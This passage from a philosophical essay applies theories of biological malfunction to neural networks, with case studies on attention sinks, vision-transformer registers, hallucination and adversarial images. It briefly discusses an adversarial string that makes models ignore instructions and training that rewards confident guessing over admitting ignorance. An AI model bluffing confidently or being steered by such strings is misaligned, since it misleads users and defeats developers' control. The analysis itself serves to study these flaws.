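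After those 200 years, though, cataracts count as normal, and after a thousand years no clear lenses remain in the comparison. Boorse would presumably accept some limit on the period, because he thinks functions can lapse. In his 2024 paper, he gives the eyes of blind cave fish as an example. The period must therefore be long enough to outlast an epidemic but short enough for the cave fish to lose a function their ancestors had, and statistics alone can't determine its length.

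Garson instead objects that Boorse has given up one of the main attractions of his theory. Boorse had argued against theories that define functions by their history. He said that, intuitively, the parts of a lion that sprang into existence with no ancestors would still have functions, and that biologists often assign functions without thinking about the past. But if what counts as typical depends on centuries of history, the instant lion's parts have no functions, because there is no record of what such parts typically do. Garson concludes that neither argument can still support Boorse's theory.

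This seems correct, but it does limited damage to Boorse's theory. As Garson says, losing these arguments doesn't make the theory false. The theory also still differs from Neander's, because she uses history to explain why a trait exists, while Boorse uses it only to record how well the trait has worked. A developer who wants to know whether a network is faulty has no particular reason to require an account that leaves out history.

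Rubner tries to keep typicality without appealing to history. On his account, a part has a function relative to a goal and a set of circumstances. Polar bear fur has the function of reducing heat loss in Arctic conditions, so it still has that function relative to those conditions even if the ice melts. This handles a change in the bears' surroundings, but it seems less helpful if the fur itself grows thin in nearly every bear, because if past bears don't count, too few bears would have thick fur for it to be typical.

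Kraemer designed his statistical theory to handle epidemic and universal diseases. He also considers a trait that has no occasion to perform its function for several generations, and says it keeps the function as long as it would typically have performed it if the occasion had arisen. This is sensible, but it relies on how traits would behave and not only on what they have done. Casini, who covers Kraemer's theory in a review of attempted repairs, denies that statistics can capture how traits would behave. Kraemer's provision also wouldn't help the networks that never saw a plus sign, because they would typically have failed if someone had asked them to add.

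The long baseline has a more serious problem for networks, because their numbers can grow so quickly. Suppose that the total number of models ever built doubles every year, and that a previously unseen flaw has affected every model built in the last *t* years. Models built before then make up 2^(−*t*) of the total, so flawed models make up 1 − 2^(−*t*). The flawed models fall 1/√(2^*t* − 1) standard deviations below the historical mean.

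| Time since the flaw became universal | Flawed share of all models ever built | Standard deviations below the mean | Malfunction, at a cutoff of two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5.6% | 4.1 | Yes |
| 3 months | 15.9% | 2.3 | Yes |
| 4 months | 20.6% | 1.96 | No |
| 1 year | 50% | 1.0 | No |
| 3 years | 87.5% | 0.4 | No |

The epidemic of cataracts would take two centuries to become normal, but this flaw would take a little under four months. After a year, half of all the models in history would have the flaw, so even a standard based on the median would be about to fail. If the number of models grew tenfold each year, the flaw would become normal in about five weeks.

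A developer could slow this down by giving each year equal weight, however many models it produced. With five years of history, a universal flaw would then take one year to reach a fifth of the total. But someone has to choose the number of years, and older models may also be worse. Suppose that sound models now copy 94% of strings correctly, flawed ones copy 61%, and the models of a few years ago managed only 30%. Compared with those older models, a flawed model looks excellent. Boorse could rely on the past because the design of a species changes slowly, but networks lack that stability, at least while developers keep improving them.

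For some flaws, a network's own past is a better standard than its siblings. If a network could add at an early checkpoint but not at the final one, comparing the two checkpoints reveals the loss. But this standard abandons Boorse's practice of comparing individuals only with others of the same age, which made the decline of old people normal in his theory. It also risks counting useful changes as faults, because a network may drop an early habit when it learns something better.

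None of these versions helps with a flaw that was present from the start. If every network of a new design has been unable to count past twenty since the first one finished training, neither the class nor any single network has an earlier period without the flaw to serve as a comparison. The first networks of such a design resemble the instant lion. Models of other designs may count well, but including them would change the reference class and would require a reason for grouping such different designs together.

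### Treating what is not a disease

Boorse can also accept that some common conditions are not diseases. In 1977 he was ready to do this for ageing and minor deformities, if nobody found a better way to accommodate them. He could do so because he had already separated whether a condition is a disease from whether to treat it. If a critic showed that doctors draw the line between normal and diseased at different points for different organs because of what people value, Boorse would say that the doctors were choosing to treat some normal conditions.

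People also have a great deal of disease that no one treats. In his 2024 paper, Boorse points out that about half the population may have emphysema, going by the lung damage that pathologists find, while only 18 people in 1,000 have ever been told by a doctor or other health worker that they have it. A pathologist and a family doctor can both use the word "emphysema" and differ by a factor of 25 or more about how common it is, because the family doctor mostly wants to know who needs help.

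A developer can reason in the same way. If none of fifty networks can add and customers want them to, the developer has a good reason to fix them, whether or not the inability is a malfunction. Boorse also distinguishes having a disease from being likely to get one. Having an appendix is not a disease, although only people with an appendix can get appendicitis, and lacking immunity to the common cold isn't a disease either. Similarly, if a certain string of nonsense makes every model of some type ignore its instructions, the weakness may be normal, but the developer has reason enough to remove it because attackers can exploit it.

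The objection is much weaker for decisions of this sort, because the developer and the critic agree that the networks can't add and that someone should do something about it. They disagree only about whether to call the problem a malfunction.

It is harder for Boorse than for a developer to accept that a universal condition is normal. He set out to explain which conditions medicine classifies as diseases, and he said in 1977 that doctors are prepared to regard a whole population as functioning abnormally. If his theory counts a universal condition as normal when medical textbooks call it a disease, the theory fails by his own test. Engineers have no comparable catalogue of network diseases, so they can define "malfunction" narrowly without contradicting an established practice.

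But this reply fails when a rule makes action depend on whether something is abnormal. Boorse discusses the legal case of Mary Mallon, known as Typhoid Mary, which depended on such a classification. She carried typhoid bacteria without symptoms, and New York confined her because she infected others. The city's charter allowed the Board of Health to confine anyone "sick" with an infectious disease. In 1909 her lawyer argued that she was healthy because she had no symptoms. The judge sent her back into custody, apparently because the bacteria in her stool samples were enough to make her legally sick.

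Suppose the court had used the statistical criterion instead, and most New Yorkers had carried typhoid as she did. Carrying it would then have been normal, and the Board would have had no power to confine anyone, even though the danger to people not yet infected would have been much greater. Telling the Board that it might have good reasons to act even without a disease would not have helped, because the charter gave it no authority to act on those reasons.

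Developers can easily write rules like this for networks. Suppose a company trains a thousand networks to check doses of medicine, and an automatic test releases any network that scores no more than two standard deviations below the mean. Because of an error in the training data, all the networks approve the same dangerous doses. Their scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 1 point. The test holds back the about 23 networks that score below 68% and releases the other 977, which are hardly any better. An engineer who looked at the scores might well stop the release, but the company introduced the test to avoid having engineers review them.

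A rule should sometimes ignore what everyone has in common. Boorse observes that coronary atherosclerosis is useless as a risk factor if nearly every adult has it, so treatment guidelines that mention it must refer to diagnosed cases. Similarly, a company that can repair only ten networks this week has reason to begin with the ones that are worse than the rest. That comparison would not show whether any of the thousand is fit to check doses. For that, the company could add a minimum score to its rule, but it would have to base the minimum on something other than the networks' own scores.

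## Judging how well a part works, not how common its state is

Boorse's theory may already provide a way to set a minimum score for the dose-checking networks. The levels of efficiency have to be ranked before anyone can count how many parts are at each one, and the ranking depends on what a part contributes to its system's goals. Schwartz keeps this ranking but relies less on frequency, as does Hausman in *Health and Functional Efficiency* (2014). Both philosophers are broadly sympathetic to Boorse.

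### Letting consequences move the cutoff

Boorse's graph shows how common each level of functioning is. Schwartz adds a second curve that shows how much harm each level does. If low levels do serious harm, the cutoff for malfunction moves up and more of the population falls below it. If they do no harm, the cutoff moves down, perhaps so far that nobody falls below it. So 30% of a breed of dogs can have malfunctioning hips, because those dogs have trouble walking. A 20-year-old whose heart pumps out 50% of its blood with each beat is healthy, even if the hearts of everyone else his age pump out more.

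Schwartz illustrates this with two imaginary brain areas, A1 and A2, which both help to coordinate movement and lose cells every year. Among 70-year-old men, the weakest 30% of A1s cause symptoms of moderate Parkinson's disease, but only the weakest 2% of A2s do. He expects doctors to call 30% of the A1s and 2% of the A2s dysfunctional, even though both areas vary along a bell curve. This seems right, since doctors would start from the symptoms and look for their cause.

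Schwartz counts only effects that significantly reduce the ability of a part, or of the whole organism, to do something that has long been standard in the species, such as seeing, speaking or running. The loss of an ability that liver cells have had for thousands of years also counts, even if the liver as a whole works as well as before. A test based only on lifespan and number of children would be too narrow, because a blind person in a supportive society may live as long as anyone else and have as many children. But if every unwelcome effect counted, a man who wanted a higher ejection fraction out of vanity would have a diseased heart.

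Schwartz doesn't discuss networks, but applying the proposal to them helps with flaws that many models share. If ten of fifty sibling networks have seed 17's copying fault, they count as normal under the statistical criterion. Under Schwartz's proposal they don't have to, because copying is a standard activity of the class and the fault lowers a network's score by about a third.

But what counts as "standard" still depends on what is typical. If none of the fifty networks can add, adding isn't a standard activity of the class, so the inability to add has no consequence that Schwartz would count. A new network design has no long history that we could use instead to decide what is standard. Schwartz also gives no formula for how far consequences should move the cutoff, and he accepts that some arbitrariness will remain.

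### Comparing efficiency without counting

Hausman compares two versions of a part by asking which would make its system more likely to reach a given goal, assuming the other parts work adequately. He doesn't need to refer to a population to make this comparison. Too much thyroid hormone causes diarrhoea, muscle weakness and weight loss, and too little causes obesity, fatigue and fainting, regardless of how many people have such levels. A doctor also can't use statistics on hormone levels to determine whether Jack's overactive thyroid works better or worse than Jill's underactive one.

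Judging how well a part works requires specifying a goal, because a part can serve one goal and hinder another. The blood vessels in a malignant tumour may be very good at helping the tumour grow, which shortens the patient's life.

Once physiologists can compare efficiency, Hausman thinks, it matters little to their theory where they draw the line between healthy and pathological. Suppose that George's hip hurts too much for him to walk more than a couple of blocks, while Peter can walk for miles but can't jog. Peter's hip is healthier than George's, wherever the line falls. People still need a line for practical purposes, such as deciding who qualifies for disability payments, and Hausman draws it with three rules:

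- If the best level of functioning is readily attainable, it defines health, even if few people reach it. His example is teeth that are entirely free of decay.
- If a level of functioning seriously threatens the system's goals, it is pathological however common it is. His examples include severe diarrhoea, fever, paralysis and vertigo.
- Between these limits, a part is healthy if it works about as well as the median part or not much worse, and pathological if it works significantly worse.

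He doesn't make the best level the standard in every case, because pathology would then be everywhere.

Even the rule about the median differs from a cutoff in standard deviations, because it depends on how much worse a part works than the median part and not on the spread of the population. Seed 17 scores roughly 33 points below the median network whether one, ten or twenty of the fifty networks have its fault, so it malfunctions in all three cases.

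Thorell (2021), in *Pathology as Reduced Efficiency*, objects that Hausman's definition of efficiency only ranks parts and doesn't measure how much worse one is than another. Thorell instead imagines putting the part into a standard member of the reference class, and divides the resulting life expectancy by that member's original one. If a standard 60-year-old man can expect another 20 years, but would have only 0.2 years with the bone marrow of a man with acute leukaemia, that marrow has an efficiency of 0.01. Task scores make a rough version of this ratio easy to calculate for networks. Seed 17's score is about 0.65 of a sound sibling's. Someone still has to choose how low a ratio is too low, but training more faulty siblings wouldn't change Seed 17's ratio.

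When more than half the networks have a fault, the median doesn't help, and we have to rely on Hausman's other rules. In the class where 97 models score 40 and three score 90, a score of 40 may well threaten the goal. But Hausman's rule about threats requires that levels that do serve the goal be "not extremely rare", and three models in a hundred may or may not meet that condition. He also states the rule as a comparison with what is readily attainable. If no model in the class works, only that version can apply, so whether a universal flaw counts as a malfunction depends almost entirely on what "readily attainable" means.

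### Poisons, and inputs that defeat every model

In 2010 Elselijn Kingma posed a dilemma for statistical theories, which Thorell retells. A healthy woman named Carol digests at full capacity after a meal. When she fasts or exercises, her digestive system nearly shuts down, and that is healthy too. If a theory of health ignores situations, it classes everyone who is exercising as having a diseased gut, so it has to compare Carol with people in the same situation. But if she swallows a poison that paralyses her digestion, her digestion is typical of people who have swallowed that poison, so the theory classes her as healthy. It would class liver failure after a paracetamol overdose as healthy for the same reason.

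Hausman replied in 2011 that it can be normal to acquire an incapacity in some situation without the incapacity itself being normal. Most people can digest a meal, but Carol can't after the poison. In his 2014 paper, Hausman compares how a part functions with how such parts function in "benchmark" environments, which are widespread, long-lasting and stable, and in which the part's abilities make a difference. Scurvy is typical where there is no vitamin C, but it is still a disease there because such places aren't benchmark environments. In *Functions Must Be Performed at Appropriate Rates in Appropriate Situations* (2014), Garson and Piccinini similarly call a part dysfunctional if it can't work at an adequate rate in the situations where such parts typically contribute to survival.

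Kingma answered Hausman in 2016 with the example of pregnancy. Compared with women in general, a pregnant woman is less able to run and lift, and her immune system is partly suppressed, but doctors don't call these diseases. Thorell replies that any woman would have the same limitations if she were pregnant, so the pregnant woman's underlying dispositions are no different from other women's.

This works for pregnancy but seems to count digestion stopped by some poisons as normal. Anyone's digestion would stop with that poison in the stomach. If the poison is part of the situation, as the fetus is, then Carol's dispositions are also the same as everyone else's. Thorell assumes that the poison has changed Carol's digestive system, so that it would fail after an ordinary meal. That is reasonable for lasting damage, but less so for a poison that blocks digestion only while it is present.

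Inputs to a neural network usually resemble the temporary poison, because running a trained network doesn't change its weights. (This application to networks is an extrapolation.) Suppose again that a certain nonsense string makes every model of some type ignore its instructions. When the next user starts a new conversation, the model is unchanged. It hasn't acquired any incapacity, so Hausman's 2011 reply doesn't apply. But every model of that type has a permanent tendency to fail on that string.

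Benchmark environments are more useful here. If the string appears only when an attacker types it, it isn't part of a benchmark environment, and the weakness is like human susceptibility to poison, which isn't a disease. If every model fails at two-digit subtraction, which users often ask for, the failure occurs in a benchmark environment, and it is a malfunction if better performance is readily attainable. Schwartz's proposal might be stricter about the string, because following instructions is a standard activity of such models and he doesn't say that the harm must occur in ordinary conditions.

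Choosing the benchmark is harder for networks than for organisms. Humans have always needed vitamin C, but what people ask of language models can change within months, so few of the models' environments stay stable for long.

### Attention sinks

A trait shared by nearly all models of a kind need not be a flaw. Attention sinks are a good test of Hausman's view because researchers disagree about whether they are a flaw.

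Most language models are transformers, a design built around attention heads. At each position, a head assigns a weight to every token so far, and a formula called softmax makes the weights positive and sum to one. When none of those tokens has information useful to the head, the weight still has to go somewhere, usually to the first token, which is often just a marker for the start of the text.

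Xiao and colleagues named this pattern the attention sink in 2023. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026), Xiao's team was trying to process long texts efficiently by keeping only recent tokens in memory. This worked until the first few tokens dropped out, and then the model's prediction error rose by orders of magnitude. Keeping the first four tokens restored its performance.

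Sinks are large and common. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 15-billion-parameter model gave 46.7% of its attention to the first token on average, and 83% in one layer. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports strong sinks in about 80% of the attention heads of Llama 3.1 405B, counting a head if it gave the first token at least 30% of its attention on average.

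Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit how much information attention mixes between tokens. Each layer of attention does some mixing, and in a deep model too much would make the tokens' representations hard to tell apart. A head that attends to a nearly empty first token adds little to the mixture. To test this, they changed one word of a prompt for the model Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through the network. It spread much further when they removed the start marker. They also examined a head that responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head attends to the start marker, which contributes very little to its output, so the head is effectively switched off.

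They also argue, less convincingly, that sinks must be important because they are widespread and arise from training without being designed. A bug in the training data can also produce a widespread trait that nobody designed. Boorse relied on natural selection to link what is typical with what works, but training differs from natural selection because it never compares a model that has sinks with one that has a better off switch.

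Qiu and colleagues made that comparison by training models with such a switch, a gate that multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1. The model computes these numbers from the current token, so a head can output almost nothing without using a sink. They also tried weaker gates. In the table, perplexity measures error in predicting text, so lower is better. MMLU tests general knowledge, and GSM8k tests school mathematics.

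| Gate | Attention on first token | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 | 58.79 | 52.92 |
| Separate for each head | 4.8% | 5.761 | 60.82 | 55.27 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 | 60.06 | 53.15 |
| Separate, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 | 60.05 | 52.75 |

The full gate nearly eliminated the sink and improved every score. But the gate that never went below 0.5 left the sink almost intact and still gave about half of the improvement in perplexity and 60% of that on MMLU. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the non-linearity that a gate adds, which makes each head more expressive. The improvement in scores therefore does not measure the harm that sinks do.

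Sinks appear to do the most harm on texts longer than those in training. The RULER benchmark tests how well models use long texts. At 32,000 tokens, the maximum length used in training, models scored 79.5 without the gate and 79.8 with it. When Qiu and colleagues extended the same models to 128,000 tokens without further training, the scores were 31.7 without the gate and 58.8 with it. Whether sinks threaten a model's goals may therefore depend on whether very long texts belong to its benchmark environment.

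Later work hasn't settled whether models need sinks. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) concludes that softmax transformers need them, based on tasks in which a model must respond to a trigger. The head that looks for apostrophes does this sort of task. But Sun, Canziani and colleagues report in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) that they could suppress sinks without making a model worse at predicting text, although sinks help some heads focus on nearby words. These findings are compatible if a model needs some way to switch a head off and a sink is only one way to do so.

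Developers have adopted the gate. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, note that the production model Qwen3-Next uses it, and Rizwan and colleagues describe a version of it in Kimi K3. But it may not work at every scale. When Rizwan and colleagues trained models with only about a million parameters, the gate didn't have its published effect.

### Artefact tokens in vision transformers

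A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches and treats each patch as a token. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that about 2% of the tokens in a large model called DINOv2 had a norm roughly ten times that of the rest. A token's norm is the overall size of the numbers that represent it. These artefact tokens appeared mostly in plain background areas. Models trained by two other methods also had them, but DINOv2's predecessor, DINO, did not. Of the six sizes of DINOv2 tested, only the three largest had them, and in the largest they appeared only after a third of the training.

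The artefact tokens had lost most of the information about their own patch. A simple classifier could predict a normal token's position in the image 41.7% of the time, but an artefact token's only 22.8% of the time. However, artefact tokens held much more information about the whole image than normal tokens did. A classifier could identify a type of aircraft from one artefact token 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% from a normal token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model was reusing uninformative patches as working memory. They called this "not bad in itself", but undesirable inside the patch tokens because it destroys local detail.

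They fixed this by adding a few blank tokens, called registers, that the model could use as working memory and discard at the end. The artefacts disappeared, but the effect on performance depended on the task and the model. DINOv2's accuracy at classifying images rose only from 84.3% to 84.8%, and its score for labelling each region of an image rose from 46.6 to 47.9. When they used its features to locate objects without labels, its score on one set of images rose from 35.3 to 55.4, but the score of OpenCLIP, a model trained by another method, fell from 38.8 to 37.1 on the same test.

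Hausman insists on specifying a goal, which is useful here. Artefact tokens barely affect image classification, but in DINOv2 they seriously interfere with locating objects in the image. A developer who needs only classification has little reason to call them a malfunction.

Later studies have made it less clear what problem the registers fix. *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (2025) reports artefact tokens with low norms as well as high ones. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) studies artefacts in which background patches wrongly receive high scores. It finds that registers reduce the number of high-norm tokens, but that high norm isn't the root cause of these artefacts. Removing high-norm tokens may therefore treat a symptom without fixing the underlying problem.

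The way researchers identify artefacts can also reintroduce frequency. Darcet and colleagues chose a fixed norm cutoff for DINOv2 after seeing that its tokens fell into two distinct groups. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) instead counts the top 2% of each model's tokens as outliers. Even a model whose tokens are all sound then has outliers, which is Schwartz's problem of healthy populations again. The 2% cutoff is useful for choosing which tokens to examine, but it can't show that a model has artefacts.

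### The day someone finds a fix

On texts no longer than those used in training, attention sinks don't seem to threaten a language model's goals, and the median model has them. Under Hausman's rules, they can then be a malfunction only if a better level of functioning is readily attainable. It seems to be, since the gate adds less than 2% to running time and gated models score better. But this suggests that every model without a gate began to malfunction in 2025, when Qiu and colleagues published their results, although nothing inside those models had changed. Whether a network malfunctions would then depend on what engineers know, which seems no better than making it depend on how many faulty copies they have made.

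The best reply is that a level can be attainable before anyone knows how to attain it. Thorell calls a condition readily attainable for an individual who has it in some possible world not very different from the actual one, leaving out worlds with special medical or social interventions. A smoker with scarred lungs can't get rid of the scars, but clean lungs are readily attainable in this sense because the smoker could easily not have smoked. Scurvy was a disease before anyone had heard of vitamin C, since sailors could have eaten fruit.

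The reply also works for the fifty networks that can't add because a bug deleted the plus signs from their training data. The bug could easily not have happened, so the networks malfunction, and they did even before anyone found the bug. The statistical criterion couldn't give this result.

But the reply may count too many things as malfunctions, because if every improvement that engineers will ever make was attainable all along, all current networks malfunction in countless ways. Hausman reports a question from Boorse that suggests a limit. Why do physiologists consider 20/20 vision healthy when an eagle sees much better? Boorse answers that 20/20 vision is typical of human beings. An answer based on attainability is that no human being could have had an eagle's eyes just by living differently.

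For networks, the corresponding limit could be the training recipe, meaning the architecture, the training objective and the intended data. A flaw would then be a malfunction if the same recipe could have produced a network without it. If removing the flaw required a new component, the networks would have an inferior design but wouldn't be malfunctioning. Hausman and Thorell discuss organisms, so this limit is an extrapolation from their views.

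With this limit, attention sinks in models without gates aren't a malfunction, and they didn't become one in 2025. Gates and registers are new components. Rizwan and colleagues removed almost all of the sink by changing only the training objective, but that also changes the recipe. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) removes high-norm tokens from finished models by editing the activations of the neurons that create them. This is more like surgery, which Thorell excludes.

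The limit also helps with the class in which 97 models score 40 and three score 90. The recipe has produced three sound models, so the other 97 malfunction if a sound model is *readily* attainable. At that rate, a developer would need about 33 training runs on average to get one, which is easy if a run takes a minute but hardly practical if it takes three months.

It is less clear what counts as the same recipe. If the training text contained no arithmetic, a developer who added some might be correcting the old recipe or writing a new one. This is the earlier difficulty of telling an injury from a limit. For Thorell, how close a possible world has to be is partly a matter of convention. For networks, the obvious way to decide is to ask what the developer meant the data to contain, which we can't learn by measuring the networks' efficiency.

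## Taking the standard from what training rewarded

A network's training history offers a standard of normal function that does not depend on how well similar networks work. The idea comes from the selected-effect theory, which Neander (1991) and Millikan defended for organisms and which holds that a trait's function is the effect for which selection kept it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive and breed, so only pumping is its function.

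Millikan describes two ways an item can get such a function. It may be a copy of earlier items that did a certain job, and exist partly because they did it. Or it may be the product of a device that normally does its own job by producing items of that sort. She calls the second kind of function "derived", and an item can have one without being a copy of anything.

Neither condition depends on how many items can do the job today. In the imagined epidemic of cataracts, every clouded lens would meet both conditions, because it would descend from lenses that selection kept for focusing light and would fail to focus light itself. *Evolution, dysfunction and disease*, a defence of the theory for medicine, accepts that every instance of a trait may fail at once, and calls the result "an epidemic of dysfunction". Neander objected that Boorse could not reach this verdict.

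The theory gets this result by making function depend entirely on the past. Millikan imagines molecules coming together by chance to form an exact double of a living person. The double's heart would pump as well as the original's, but it would have no function, so it could not malfunction however badly it later worked. She accepts this because nothing so complex has ever arisen by accident. Most current defenders count only the recent selection that has maintained a trait, not the selection that first produced it, so a trait can lose a function it once had.

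### How much pumping is enough

Under the selected-effects theory, a part's function is what it was selected for. A failing heart usually still pumps a little, so knowing its function is not enough to tell whether it pumps well enough. Jerome Wakefield, who defines a disorder as a harmful dysfunction and relies on this theory, proposed that selection also determines how well a part must work, because it favoured some range of performance over others.

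Schwartz objects that selection only ranks variants against each other. He imagines five inherited variants whose bearers can expect to leave 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 offspring. Selection favours the last four over the first, but it also favours the fifth over the other four. The first looks pathological, yet even 0.2 would be an advantage over a variant that kills all its bearers before they breed. The ranking therefore doesn't show where poor performance becomes failure. Schwartz adds that selection neither favoured nor disfavoured Mr Smith's weak heart in particular, because his condition is not hereditary.

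*Evolution, dysfunction and disease* admits that defenders of the theory have neglected this problem, and replies that selection does not require each trait to be as good as possible. An organism must divide limited resources among many traits, and the right share for each depends on its age and circumstances, so a person's legs are not dysfunctional just because Usain Bolt's are faster. This explains why the best performance is the wrong standard, but it is harder to see how it would give a cutoff for Mr Smith.

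Networks have the same difficulty, though applying the theory's account of malfunction to them, here and below, is an extrapolation. Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Copying 61% of strings correctly gives a lower loss than copying 60% and a higher one than copying 62%, but the loss doesn't set a cutoff below which a part counts as malfunctioning. A developer may be able to tell from the training record that certain heads are for copying. The cutoff still has to come from somewhere else, and basing it on frequency would bring back the problem of common disease. The theory needs no cutoff only when a part fails completely.

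### What does the selecting in a network

Networks do not reproduce, so something else has to take the place of natural selection. This could be the weight updates within one training run or the developers' choice of which checkpoints and models to keep.

At each update, the training program measures the loss on a small random sample of the data. It then calculates how a slight change to each weight would affect the loss, and moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The weights *s* become *s* − *η*∇*L*, where ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step.

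*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes this as a form of artificial selection, in which the function of a pattern of weights is its role in reducing the loss. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) takes a similar view from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that learning from feedback, like natural selection, can determine what counts as success. Both papers are about whether language models represent the world, and they need a standard of success because it must be possible for a representation to be wrong.

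The obvious objection is that these updates, unlike mutations, are not random. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Optimisation selective versus predictive* doubts that gradient descent is a selective process, because the post's other examples involve variation followed by selection. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* concedes the difference but argues that it is irrelevant, because either process creates a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal pursuit of it. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) places the variation at the start of training, when a large network has many random patterns in its weights. Training then strengthens the ones that reduce the error.

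Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that selection needs random variation, some states that last longer than others, and enough continuity for each state to build on the last, but not a population or reproduction. His model is a single combination lock with 23 letter wheels. Spinning all the wheels once a second would take about 10<sup>25</sup> years to hit a particular phrase, but stopping each wheel when it showed the right letter would take about ten minutes. Arthur thinks training meets his conditions because the random samples of data make the weights vary, a high loss tends to produce large changes and a low loss small ones, and the small steps provide continuity. He answers the objection that the gradient steers the variation by saying that selective breeders steer it too.

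But a part does not gain a function just by lasting a long time. A neuron that has no effect on the loss receives no updates, so its weights may outlast all the others even though training did not keep it for anything. In *Functions and Populations*, Garson (2024) holds that a thing can acquire a function without being copied, as when an infant learns that a more piercing cry brings its father and so keeps crying that way. Critics answer that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, yet nobody thinks a rock's hardness has a function. Garson therefore requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing.

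The successive states of one network are not a population in this sense, because only one of them exists at a time, but the network's parts might be. For example, once one attention head has learned to copy, few copying errors remain, so the updates do little to train other heads to copy.

Choosing among finished models fits Garson's requirement much better. If a developer trains ten networks and keeps the best, whether each one survives depends on the other nine. But Arthur would not count this as cumulative selection. He compares filtering a fixed set to the weathering of granite, which leaves the quartz and dissolves the rest without producing anything new. The selection becomes cumulative if the developer makes several variants of the winner, keeps the best of those and repeats the process. The candidate that most clearly satisfies Arthur, however, has trouble meeting Garson's requirement.

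This dispute makes little difference to most verdicts about malfunction, provided that the training updates reinforce the behaviour the developer wants. When they don't, the theory needs a way to weigh the updates against the developer's preferences. Kingsbury (2023), in *New challenges to the selected effects account of biological function*, reports a related worry from Matthewson, that selection comes in degrees while having a function apparently does not.

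### A network that never learned to copy

Seed 17 was the easiest case for the statistical criterion, but it is awkward for a standard taken from what training rewarded. A baby's malformed heart can be compared with the hearts of its ancestors, which pumped well, but Seed 17 has no ancestors because its training run began with random numbers. The heads that should do its copying have never contributed more than a few points, so nothing in the network's own history sets a higher standard for them than their current performance.

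On Millikan's account of derived functions, the heads in seed 17 can have the function of copying even though they have never copied properly. Suppose the developer kept using the training recipe because earlier runs had produced networks that copy well. The recipe then has the function of producing such networks, and the heads derive their function from the recipe's. But if all fifty networks come from the first use of a new recipe, there are no earlier runs that could have given the recipe this function.

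A developer could relax the theory and look only at what training rewarded. Copying a string correctly lowered the loss in seed 17's run, as in the other forty-nine, so training rewarded copying even though seed 17 received little of that reward. This version is easier to apply, but it no longer requires that a predecessor performed the function, a requirement Millikan and Neander consider essential.

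Either version handles damage after training well. If a faulty compression program leaves fifty finished networks unable to copy, all fifty count as malfunctioning, because training rewarded their copying heads for copying and those heads can no longer do it. But neither version helps when a bug deletes every plus sign from the training text. Training never rewarded any network in that class for adding, so none counts as malfunctioning when it can't add. Hausman's appeal to what is readily attainable gave a more sensible answer in that case.

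### Rewarded guessing

Language models often state falsehoods confidently when they do not know the answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute the persistence of this habit largely to how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

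Suppose a model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, and a wrong answer costs *c* points.

1. Silence scores 0.
2. Answering scores *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average.
3. If *c* is 0, this is simply *p*, so any answer with the slightest chance of being right beats silence.
4. If *c* is greater than 0, answering beats silence only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*).
5. To put that threshold at a chosen confidence *t*, the grader sets *c* to *t*/(1 − *t*).

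A threshold of 50% therefore requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 points and 90% requires 9. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the threshold in their instructions, so that a model can adjust to it.

A penalty for wrong answers can make a large difference. Two models might each know the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first always guesses, so on average it gets 730 right and gives its users 270 wrong answers. The second doesn't answer when it doesn't know, so it gets 700 right and none wrong. With one point per right answer and no penalty, the first model scores higher. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the first model scores −80 on average and the second still scores 700.

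If training used the scoring without a penalty, it rewarded confident guessing, so confident guessing is not a malfunction, however many models do it. Wrong guesses are not malfunctions either, just as a mating display can fail to attract a mate without malfunctioning. The silent model resembles the three sound models that a two-sided anomaly test would have discarded, but it does fall short, because training rewarded guessing and not because it is rare.

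Real training has several stages, which do not all reward the same thing. Language models first learn to predict text, with a loss that favours accurate probabilities. A model that knows nothing about someone's birthday does better by spreading probability over the year than by putting it all on one date. It will still make mistakes if it has to name a date. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if a fifth of birthdays appear only once in the training text, a model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage. The reward for bluffing comes later, when developers tune models to answer questions and compare their scores on tests.

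A developer might penalise wrong answers during the final updates, which would favour declining to answer when unsure, and then choose among the resulting checkpoints with a test that doesn't penalise them, which would favour guessing. Counting only recent selection suggests that the later stage sets the standard, but the theory has no agreed rule for combining the two.

A change of reward raises a question that Boorse asked about moths. When soot blackens the trees, pale moths lose their camouflage, but how long does it take before camouflage stops being the function of their colour? *Evolution, dysfunction and disease* replies that functions change gradually and that biologists are used to boundaries that are not sharp. Likewise, if a developer starts to penalise wrong answers, a model that still guesses after long retraining is failing at what training now rewards, but one that still guesses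 after only three updates is not, and no particular update marks the change.

### Sensitivity to tiny changes in images

An image classifier that labels a photograph correctly will often label it wrongly after an attacker changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. This weakness looks like a clear case of a shared flaw, since nearly all classifiers with ordinary training have it and an image altered to fool one often fools others.

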